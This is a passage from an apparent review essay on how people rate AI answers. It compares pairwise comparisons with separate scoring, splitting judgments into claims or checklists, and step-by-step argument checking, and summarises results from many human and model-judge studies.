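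Leniency cancels out for the same reason. The trusting rater from the earlier example, who also has a d′ of 1.28, is right only 70% of the time when rating answers alone, if half of them are correct, but would still be right 82% of the time in a comparison. Comparisons have their own bias, though. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that people choosing between two items may favour one position, whereas people judging single items may favour one verdict. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Position isn't the only possible explanation, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but showing the responses in random order would rule that out.

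The formula for pairs assumes that exactly one answer is right and that the rater's errors about the two answers are independent. Correlated errors can make comparisons more accurate. Someone who knows little chemistry may find every chemistry answer impressive, but this bias cancels out when they compare two of them. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy at d′ = 1.28 rises from 82% to 90%. The assumption that exactly one answer is right is a bigger problem, because raters usually can't tell whether it holds.

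### Does the prediction hold for people?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both formats on seven tasks unrelated to AI, five of which had known answers. They gave each task to 100 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers were randomly assigned either to enter a number for each item or to see the items in pairs and choose the one with the larger number. The researchers then turned the entered numbers into comparisons by checking which item in a pair had the higher number, counting a tie as half an error. The results for the five tasks with known answers were as follows:

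| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

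Comparing two answers was faster and more accurate than scoring each alone in all five cases. Scores contain more information than comparisons, since anyone can turn a list of scores into a ranking but not the reverse. If people compared two items by first scoring each in their heads, their comparisons could hardly have been more accurate than comparisons derived from scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way. For example, someone may have no idea how many miles separate Boston from Seattle and still be sure that Seattle is farther from Boston than New York is.

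The spelling task is the one most like checking an AI answer for errors, and its results are much less encouraging. Workers in both groups did little better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing. Those who compared paragraphs took about a quarter as long as the other group, which suggests that many of them skimmed instead of counting mistakes. A comparison can be easy because the difference is obvious, or because the rater can give a plausible verdict without checking carefully.

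Lower error per judgment doesn't always make comparisons the better choice, because each comparison provides so little information. Shah and colleagues also estimated the actual values from the answers of five workers at a time. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. The researchers advise organisers to try both formats on a few items with known answers, then use comparisons if they are sufficiently less noisy. According to their mathematical analysis, the required difference in noise doesn't depend on how many judgments the organiser collects. A company that rates AI outputs could run this pilot cheaply if it has some gold labels.

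The questions in these tasks were about quantities, such as distance or age, on which items could differ by any amount. But an answer is often either right or wrong, with nothing in between, and in that case many pairs contain no correct answer to choose.

### When both answers are right or both are wrong

If each of two answers is right half the time, independently of the other, both are right in 25% of pairs and both are wrong in another 25%. The rater's choice can only be accurate or inaccurate in the remaining half. More generally, if a share $q$ of answers is right, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is

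$$2q(1-q),$$

which never exceeds 50%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it's 18%, and nearly all of the other pairs contain two right answers. For a model that is right 20% of the time, it's 32%, and both answers are wrong in 64% of pairs. In practice, answers to the same question aren't independent, because a question that misleads a model once will often mislead it again. Pairs with two wrong answers are then more common than these figures suggest.

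A choice between two wrong answers can still give the developer useful information, as when a rater prefers an answer with one wrong date to an answer with ten. But if both answers reach the same false conclusion, the rater can only choose on other grounds, such as tone or layout. The reward model then learns to score a confident false statement higher than a hesitant one. The recorded vote looks the same as a vote between a right and a wrong answer.

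More comparisons of the same kind can't establish a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard reward model's training formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Raters can at least prefer honest answers like "I'm not sure" to confident mistakes, but only if the pairs include such answers.

### What people notice when they see two things together

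Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation when they judge each option alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed research in which people's preferences changed between the two.

In a well-known example from Hsee (1998), when people judged each dinnerware set alone, they valued a set with 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. That is hard to defend, because the larger set included the same 24 pieces. When people saw the two sets together, they preferred the larger one.

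Hsee's explanation is that people who judge something alone rely on features that are easy to evaluate, even when other features matter more. Anyone can see that a plate is broken, but it's harder to say whether 31 is a large number of pieces without another set to compare it with. Hsee (1996) called this the evaluability hypothesis and tested it in four experiments with college students.

Completeness is a similar feature of AI answers. Suppose one answer about a medicine lists four side effects in a tidy table and another lists six in a dull paragraph. A rater who sees only the table may have no reason to think that anything is missing. Seeing both answers shows the rater that the table leaves out two side effects. Contradictions between answers also help. If one answer says the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys and the other says nine, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and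 which fact to look up. Comparing answers doesn't expose a mistake that appears in both, and the agreement may even make the mistake seem correct.

Evidence from translation suggests that comparing helps people find errors. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark the position, type and severity of each error in machine translations of news. The same three translators judged each translation both alone and next to another translation of the same text. If two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked the same words in both 26.8% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 67.5% of the time when they saw the two together. For English to German, the figures were 45.1% and 78.7%.

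The translators also marked serious errors of meaning in the Chinese-to-English texts more often when they compared two translations side by side. In a sample of 50 passages from one system, Song and colleagues found many such errors that the translators hadn't marked when working on single translations. This is promising, because errors of meaning are the kind that raters of AI answers most need to catch. But the study had no gold label, so some of the extra marks could be false alarms. The translators also judged the single translations in 2023 and the pairs in 2024, and they may have become stricter or more familiar with the texts in between. The mix of errors in the English-to-German texts hardly changed.

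### Can comparison magnify style?

Comparing two answers also makes unimportant differences easier to see. A rater scoring a single answer might not think about its headings, but would notice them next to an answer without any. If both answers seem factually sound, the rater may then choose between them based on the headings.

Suppose we change the earlier model so that a wrong answer's better style improves the rater's impression of it by 0.5 in a comparison but has no effect on separate judgments. At d′ = 1.28, the rater now chooses the right answer with probability Φ((1.28 − 0.5)/√2), or 71%. That is worse than the 74% for judging one answer alone, so a moderate style effect would cancel the advantage of comparing.

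Experiments on model judges suggest that effects like this can be large. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four language models preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content or correcting its mistakes. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences when they compared the answers directly, but only about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

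A reversed preference isn't necessarily an error, since the original one may have been wrong. But Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test in which the better answer was known. Answers had to follow three formatting instructions that a program could check, and in each pair one answer followed all three while the other broke at least one. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the judges' accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy stayed about the same when they scored each answer separately.

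In a further test, both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style. The model judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when rating each alone, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Evidently, these models still chose on style even when they could call a tie.

Human raters may behave differently. Song's translators called a tie in 18.6% of Chinese-to-English comparisons and 16.2% of English-to-German ones when they chose the better of two translations. When the researchers instead inferred the winner from errors marked in each translation on its own, only about 7% were ties. This is partly because detailed error scores are rarely exactly equal, but the result shows that people are willing to call two outputs about equally good. Tripathi's results give good reason to test people for the same weakness, but they don't show that people have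 it to the same degree.

### Do raters agree more when they compare?

Most human studies of the two formats measure agreement between judges because the judgments have no gold label. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six Microsoft employees judge web pages returned for 51 search queries. The employees either rated each page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or chose the more relevant of two pages. A second assessor made the same choice as the first about 76% of the time. When the researchers inferred choices from the ratings, agreement was about 66%.

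That ten-point gap depends on how ties are broken. The researchers ordered pages with the same rating at random, which produces a lot of disagreement. If assessors would have agreed on more than about 80% of the tied pairs, the inferred choices would have shown higher agreement than the real ones. The five-point scale may therefore have hidden some agreement instead of causing disagreement.

Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 seconds for ratings. Assessors often saw a page several times, so they didn't always have to read both pages. But even when a page was new to them, the median comparison took 3.89 seconds. These quick relevance judgments differ from fact-checking two 500-word answers, where people spend most of their time reading and checking rather than choosing a verdict.

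In another version of the task, assessors could also say that they "definitely" preferred a page, but they used this option inconsistently. When one assessor definitely preferred a page, another did so only 13% to 25% of the time. But the second assessor preferred the same page, definitely or not, in 81% to 87% of these cases, compared with about 72% when the first assessor's preference was ordinary. Strong preferences were therefore more likely to be shared, which is a reason to keep this information even if raters use the scale differently.

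*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) combined the two formats. Crowdworkers judged sentences that three systems had written from structured data. In one version, they rated each sentence on an ordinary scale from 1 to 6. In the combined version, they saw the competing sentences together and gave each a number relative to a reference sentence, so a sentence twice as good as the reference got twice its number. A third version used the same open-ended numbers but showed one sentence at a time.

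When workers judged each quality in a separate task, the consistency of their scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was as follows.

| Quality judged | Six-point scale | Relative numbers, one at a time | Relative numbers, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Informativeness, which meant including all the useful information from the data, is the closest of the three qualities to correctness. The combined method hardly improved the consistency of workers' judgments of it. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, the ordinary scale was the most consistent for informativeness, at 0.93 compared with 0.72 for the combined method. Comparing answers seems to have helped most with vague qualities, for which workers had no clear standard. A rater who can check an answer against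 its source already has a standard, so a second answer may add little.

Art experts also agree more when they compare works than when they rate each alone. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores, where 1 means identical rankings. It was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The comparisons required 45,900 judgments and the scores only 3,750, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they used equal numbers.

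These are judgments of taste, so higher agreement can't mean higher accuracy. Even for factual answers, comparing two answers could raise agreement just by leading more raters to choose the one with the more attractive layout.

Filtering the ratings after they are collected can also raise agreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five preferences per pair, kept only the three most similar, and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. This raised a measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it further, to 0.878. Such filtering is a sensible way to avoid training on doubtful cases, but it didn't make any rater more accurate. If two raters fell for a persuasive mistake and a third caught it, the procedure could even discard the pair, including the third rater's correct judgment.

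### How often do ratings and comparisons conflict?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both formats on the same 1,000 AI answers. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared them in 500 pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item, then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one preferred in the direct comparison. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs.

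Most of the disagreement between the two formats involved ties, which makes it less alarming. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, or about one in three of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Raters also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's pairwise choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, was about 63%. Much of the apparent conflict between formats may therefore be the usual disagreement between people. The format probably still has some effect, because the comparison between formats used two verdicts that each combined three people's judgments, and such verdicts should agree more often than one person agrees with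 a group.

The researchers also tried a third format, in which crowdworkers saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. Although separate scoring used the same scale, it produced a different winner in 58% of 500 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see both answers. To be sure, they would need to know how often two rounds of separate scoring would produce different winners.

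It's unclear which format makes people care more about accuracy, even if the format does change what they attend to. In the paper's abstract, raters gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing answers. In an example in the main text, however, people comparing two answers favoured the denser one, while people scoring it separately marked it down for density and for not following the instructions. A few examples can't settle this, and there was no gold label for correctness.

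The choice of format can still affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. Human raters judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model. In direct comparisons, the language model won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored each answer separately, the gains over no selection were 5 and 4.3 points respectively, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A company that both trains and tests its models with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much they have improved.

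### Asking for both

Raters can see two answers together on one form and mark each for correctness as well as choose the one they prefer. They can then use the differences between the answers to find errors, and can record that both are wrong.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this form to build a training dataset for the chip company Nvidia. Raters saw a prompt and two responses, and scored each response on five qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. They then said which was better and by how much. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look closely for differences. Raters could choose "Neither response is valid" if both were too bad for a comparison to be meaningful.

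The ratings and preferences agreed far more closely than in Bansal's study. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, partly because the same people gave both judgments within a few minutes and presumably wanted to be consistent. The preferences still added information, because the combined preference favoured one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

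The researchers also trained reward models on each kind of judgment and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. A model trained on helpfulness scores was right 93.0% of the time. Models trained only on preferences were right between 91.5% and 92.7% of the time, depending on the training formula, and the best model, trained on both, reached 94.1%. On pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems, the score-trained model got 95.8%, and the preference-trained models got between 94.8% and 97.9%. The choice of formula mattered about as much as the choice between scores and preferences. These results measure the accuracy of the reward models, not that of the people who supplied the training data.

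Scores can also give comparisons a fixed reference point. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, then placed the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Comparisons of factual answers could similarly include some answers with gold labels. If raters consistently preferred an unverified answer to one that experts had verified, that would be some evidence that the unverified answer was correct, though raters might simply prefer its style.

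An option like "Neither response is valid" doesn't fully solve the problem of two wrong answers. Raters will use it for gibberish, but probably not for two polished answers that both recommend the wrong dose. Judgments that both options are bad can also be unreliable. When one of Carterette's assessors marked both pages in a pair as bad, another did the same only 57% of the time. Marking each answer's correctness separately is more precise, and it distinguishes a wrong answer from a merely unhelpful one.

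These marks will contain errors too. If each answer in 100 pairs is right half the time, both answers will be wrong in 25 pairs on average. An unbiased rater with a d′ of 1.28 who judges the two answers independently will mark both wrong in about 14 of those 25. The rater will also mark both answers wrong in about 11 other pairs, most of which contain one right answer. If the developer discards all the pairs with two "wrong" marks, the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong falls from 25% to 15%. That reduction is useful, but the developer also loses about 10 of the 50 pairs that could have taught the reward model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

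Better marks would make this trade more attractive, and the design of the form may affect them. Raters' general impression of a response can influence their judgments of specific errors, so it seems safer to ask about correctness before asking for a preference. A mediocre answer may also look correct next to a terrible one. The form could reduce this risk by having raters mark the first answer before the second appears, then letting them change their marks once both are visible, since they may notice that the answers contradict each other.

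To find out whether any of this makes people more accurate, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to single answers, plain comparisons or the combined form, using the same AI answers with gold labels. Some pairs would need to contain two right answers, and others two wrong ones. Plain comparisons are least informative for these pairs, so a study that left them out would make plain comparisons look better than they are.

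## Does splitting a judgment into smaller questions help?

A rater judging whether a long answer is correct can easily miss one false sentence in the middle. Decomposition means replacing the overall judgment with several smaller ones and then combining them, which makes the rater look at each piece. People usually agree more about the pieces than about the whole, and programmers fix far more faulty programs when the code is sensibly divided. There is much less evidence that decomposition makes the overall judgment more accurate, and raters may do little better than guess when the questions are badly chosen.

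### Three ways to split

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a one-day walking tour of Pisa for their elderly grandparents. An organiser could split the job of judging the plan in any of these ways:

| Split by | Questions for the rater | Usual way to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Is the information accurate? Does the plan suit older walkers? Is it clearly written? | Add or average the scores, sometimes with weights |
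| Part of the output | Does the tower have eight storeys? Does the cathedral open at ten? | Reject the plan if any claim is false, or report the share that are true |
| Part of the task | How long is the route? Where can people rest? Does it all fit into the opening hours? | Use the answers to work out whether the plan would succeed |

A rater who judges a plan one criterion at a time still has to read the whole plan for each question. Splitting the output lets the rater concentrate on one sentence, and lets several people share the work. For other kinds of output, a rater can answer a similarly small question by running a program on one input or searching the web for one claim. Splitting the task takes more thought, because someone has to work out what a good plan requires. But it can reveal a problem that no sentence in the plan mentions, such as a two-mile stretch without a bench.

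### How small mistakes add up

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them false. A rater flags a false claim with probability 0.8 and a true one with probability 0.02, and each flag is independent of the others. If a single flag is enough to reject the answer, the answer gets through only when the rater misses the false claim and flags none of the nine true ones. The chance of rejection is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.98^{9} \approx 0.83.$$

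The chance of rejecting an answer whose ten claims are all true is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

A rater who wrongly flags one true claim in 50 wrongly rejects nearly one correct answer in five. The rater's sensitivity (d′) is 2.90 for single claims but 1.87 for whole answers, and sensitivity for whole answers keeps falling as they get longer.

| Number of claims | Rejects a fully correct answer | Rejects an answer with one false claim | d′ for the whole answer |
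|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 83% | 1.87 |
| 30 | 45% | 89% | 1.33 |
| 100 | 87% | 97% | 0.81 |

Every extra true claim is another chance of a false alarm. This doesn't mean that raters should judge long answers as a whole, since they would presumably miss more errors that way too. It does mean that one person's single flag is a poor reason to reject a long answer. Here are some alternatives for the ten-claim answer:

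| Reject the answer if | Rejects a fully correct answer | Rejects an answer with one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| One rater flags any claim | 18% | 83% |
| One rater flags two or more claims | 2% | 14% |
| A second rater confirms any flag | 0.4% | 64% |
| Two out of three raters flag the same claim | 1% | 90% |

Requiring two flags nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses most answers with only one false claim. It works much better when there are several, rejecting 91% of answers in which three of ten claims are false. Having a second rater check only the flagged claims adds little work, because there is about one flag per flawed answer and one per five correct answers. Using three raters for every claim gives the best results of these options but triples the work. All these figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. That is optimistic, because a falsehood that sounds plausible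 to one rater will often sound plausible to the next.

Many studies instead report the share of claims that are true. An answer with one false claim out of ten scores 90%, and padding it with ten true but trivial claims raises the score to 95%. If the false claim is the dose of a medicine, both scores are misleading. The organiser could give the dose more weight, but someone has to decide how much, and the right weights differ between questions.

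Point systems can have the same weakness when experts write the criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which an AI judge marked three AI-written legal judgments using the exam committee's own criteria and the correct legal analysis. The AI judge gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Human graders might have done better than the AI judge, but it makes sense to treat some criteria as requirements rather than as points that an answer can make up elsewhere.

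### Do people agree more about small claims?

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with judgments of their clauses. The 120 summaries averaged a little over 200 words and covered science-fiction stories and biomedical articles that were thousands of words long. Three raters either scored how faithful a whole summary was to its source or marked each clause as supported or unsupported. When they marked clauses, the summary's score was the share that were supported.

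On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 for whole-summary ratings to 6.8 for clause-based scores on the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on the biomedical articles. The drop was smaller (11.7 to 9.3) when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the articles, which made the summaries more like what a chatbot would write.

These results concern agreement, and some of the improvement would occur even if raters were no better at judging clauses. An average of 20 yes-or-no marks varies less than one overall mark because chance mistakes partly cancel out. Two people with the same opinion of a summary can also give it different overall marks, such as 60 and 80. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

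Krishna's study did include one test of accuracy. The researchers planted errors, such as a wrong name or an added "not", in 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. But nobody judged the same summaries as a whole, so we can't tell whether splitting them helped. If raters were equally accurate on altered and unaltered clauses, a rater checking a faultless summary of 20 clauses would still flag at least one of them 77% of the time.

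Checking clauses is also slow. Raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for 20 clauses, and most said they still needed to read the whole source. Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in much the same order as checking all of them. Checking half may be enough to compare systems, but it can easily miss a single false claim. The rater in the ten-claim example would reject the flawed answer only 46% of the time after checking five claims.

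In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) divided a reference summary, rather than the summary being judged, into short facts called atomic content units. Crowdworkers marked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary, and the summary's score was the share of those facts it contained. Agreement among workers was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When workers from the same pool scored whole summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, agreement was 0.22 to 0.35.

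Workers agreed most on whole-summary scores when they hadn't seen the article. Their agreement seems to have reflected a shared preference for longer summaries. Across 12 systems, the average scores from workers who saw the article correlated at 0.93 with the scores from workers who didn't, and at 0.88 with summary length. Scores based on content units, which the researchers adjusted for length, were almost unrelated to either set of overall scores.

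This is good evidence that small questions can stop raters from relying on a general impression. But the workers checked only whether the summary covered the reference, so the result doesn't show that small questions improve fact-checking. A summary that included every fact in the reference and three invented ones would lose points for the inventions only through the adjustment for length.

Some small claims are hard to judge too. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five people checked 560 claims from AI answers about the news, mostly using nine or ten articles per question. Agreement was 0.49 on the same kind of scale. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the others. An organiser could use reports of uncertainty to decide which claims need a second rater. The figures don't measure accuracy, because the majority verdict of the same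 people became the gold label for most claims.

The answers in that test averaged 28 claims each, and 26% of the claims lacked full support. Nearly every answer probably had at least one such claim, so rejecting answers for a single flaw would leave almost none. A developer choosing between these answers would need to know how serious the flaws were.

Researchers also haven't settled on how to divide an answer into claims. Liu and colleagues define a unit as a fact that needs no further splitting to avoid ambiguity, but *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that this definition is ambiguous. If one person divides a false sentence into four claims and another divides it into two, the same answer may receive different scores.

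### Good and bad checklists

A checklist is a set of yes-or-no criteria for one particular prompt. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much human accuracy depends on who writes the checklist. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Experts wrote two to ten criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. These included needs the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for the elderly.

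Two people then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better response 92.0% of the time with the experts' checklists and 61.0% of the time with checklists written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. In one case, a user had asked for a fetishistic description of a real singer. The experts' criteria favoured a polite refusal, while the model's favoured the response with the most detail.

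The 31-point gap in accuracy is large even for a sample of 100. But nobody judged the pairs without a checklist, so we can't tell whether Gemini's checklists helped or did harm. If unaided raters would have scored 55%, both kinds of checklist helped, but if they would have scored 75%, only the experts' did and Gemini's made raters less accurate. The result is a reason to be cautious about systems such as TICK, which use a language model to write the checklist, although newer models may write better ones.

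Criteria written by experts don't guarantee accuracy either. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work, such as client emails and lists of questions for jurors. For each of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either scored one version using a detailed rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) or chose the better of two. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts reviewed them.

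| Method | Correlation with the intended order | Individual judgments that match the intended order |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a rubric | 0.150 | 54.2% |
| Choosing the better version | 0.908 | 66.9% |

Choosing also took less than half the time. The difference looks very large in the correlations because they combine several judgments per task, which removes much of the noise from the comparisons. For individual judgments, the gap is about 13 points. The gold label was the intended order, which measures overall quality rather than factual correctness.

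Splitting may not explain the whole gap, because the lawyers who used a rubric saw one version at a time while the others saw two, and comparing is often easier than scoring. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues would need a third group that applied the rubric to two versions side by side. Still, the rubrics plausibly caused some of the gap, since a rubric directs attention to the qualities its author thought of, and an experienced lawyer may notice others.

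*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that human and AI marks matched about 20 points better when judges chose between two options for each criterion instead of three. Chance could explain most of that gain, because random guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure with two equally common options and about 0.33 with three. Clearer wording may not improve accuracy either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

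### Criteria that raters can't keep apart

Splitting by criterion works best if the rater can answer each question separately, which Hosking's crowdworkers often couldn't do. When a response had been written for a different prompt, they marked it down for self-contradiction as well as for factual errors. They also noticed less repetition in assertive responses than the researchers did. When a general impression influences ratings of specific qualities in this way, psychologists call it a halo effect.

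A halo effect makes a set of scores look more informative than it is. Suppose a rater gives five scores, each with some error. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the scores come from the same impression, averaging reduces it by only 8%, so the five scores are little more informative than one.

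Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as partial remedies. Using a different rater for each criterion should also help, because the person scoring accuracy won't have already given an unfair score for style that could influence them. But each rater would still form a general impression of the response, so some halo effect would remain.

### Splitting a hard problem into easier ones

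The largest gains come from an experiment on repairing code. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to fix faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Some programs were in their original form, while others had been reorganised by a language model into short functions, each with a description of the subproblem it was supposed to solve. The researchers compared the two forms' outputs on test cases to check that reorganising a program hadn't changed what it did.

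The 19 less expert programmers fully repaired 30.0% of the original programs and 63.3% of the reorganised ones. The 11 experts, who included six olympiad medallists, fully repaired 56.7% and 90%. The less expert group took 40 minutes to get the original programs to pass an average of 68% of their tests, and 12 minutes with the reorganised ones. Reorganising the code helped very little on easy problems.

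The study measured repair and speed. Because every program had a bug, it can't show how often people would accept a faulty program or reject a good one. People usually have to find a bug before they can fix it, so the reorganised code probably helped them find bugs too. But Wen and colleagues didn't test the reorganisation on programs with the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which matter most when a rater doesn't know whether a program has a bug.

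The benefit depended on how the researchers divided the code. Turning every loop and "if" statement into its own function helped less than the method they developed, which used examples of how well earlier programmers had done with different divisions. People who looked at two versions without repairing either picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing such examples. An organiser should therefore test a new rating form on real raters instead of trusting that it looks helpful.

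GPT-4 also judged its own programs more accurately after the reorganisation. On one set of problems, its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. Most of its programs for those problems were wrong, though, so its accuracy may have risen only because it became more likely to call any program wrong.

### What falls between the parts

Some errors don't belong to any one part. Every opening time and walking time in the Pisa plan could be correct, and the day could still be too short for all of it. Similarly, an answer can state several facts correctly and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

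Raters could answer extra questions about how the parts fit together, but there may be many of these, since even ten claims form 45 pairs. If the rater in the earlier example checked every pair as well as every claim, and still raised a false alarm on 2% of checks, the chance of rejecting a fully correct answer would rise from 18% to 67%. It's more practical to ask about a few important connections, such as whether the conclusion follows.

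Checking claims one by one does not reveal omissions. If the plan leaves out rest breaks, no claim in it mentions them, so the rater has nothing to mark as false. The rater needs another source for the missing item, such as Liu's reference summaries or the checklists that Zhang's experts wrote from the prompt. Either source can reveal only an omission that its author thought of. Dividing up the task can sometimes reveal an omission without a reference. One program in Wen's study handled two special cases, and after the model had put each into its own function, people quickly realised that a third was missing.

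Claims can also lose their context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which a rater can't check without knowing who "he" is and which company he ran. Replacing the pronouns with names solves this if the names are correct.

Splitting the evidence too finely can also lead to wrong judgments. Suppose an answer states that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One article mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third explains the company's healthcare strategy. A rater who compared the claim with each article separately would find it unsupported all three times, even though the articles together support it.

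### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested evaluations in which no judge saw the whole argument. It hoped that people who each checked a small step could eventually work together to evaluate arguments too long or too specialised for any one of them to follow in full.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, either a smaller claim with its quotations or the main claim with the smaller claims, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

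The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations for and against it, and 69% with the full two-level argument. With the full argument, the method accepted 1 of the 25 false claims but only 10 of the 24 true ones. It rejected many true claims because one weak step was enough to reject an argument, as in the ten-claim example.

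These figures measure accuracy, but they depend on the passing mark for a step, which Ought chose after seeing the results and separately for each version. With three other settings, accuracy on the full arguments ranged from 55% to 67%. The experiment also can't show whether two levels are better than one, or whether judging by steps is better than reading the whole review, because the only people who read the reviews were the experts who supplied the gold labels.

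With a more typical passing mark, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was split into two smaller claims, that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading. Together these sound convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

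True claims sometimes failed because the evidence for them was spread across many sentences. One review describes a woman who puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. According to Ought, the paragraph as a whole suggests the film is good, although no single sentence does. A judge who sees only a few short quotations from it has little reason to believe the reviewer liked the film. Ought expected larger arguments to help in such cases but didn't test this.

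## Does having to give reasons make raters more accurate?

A rationale is the reason or evidence a rater gives for a verdict. In a large crowdsourcing experiment, people who had to copy out a supporting passage as a rationale judged web pages much more accurately than people who gave only a verdict. But having to explain a preference can also change it for the worse. Reading someone else's reasons has less predictable effects, because a good argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive.

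### What a reason can add

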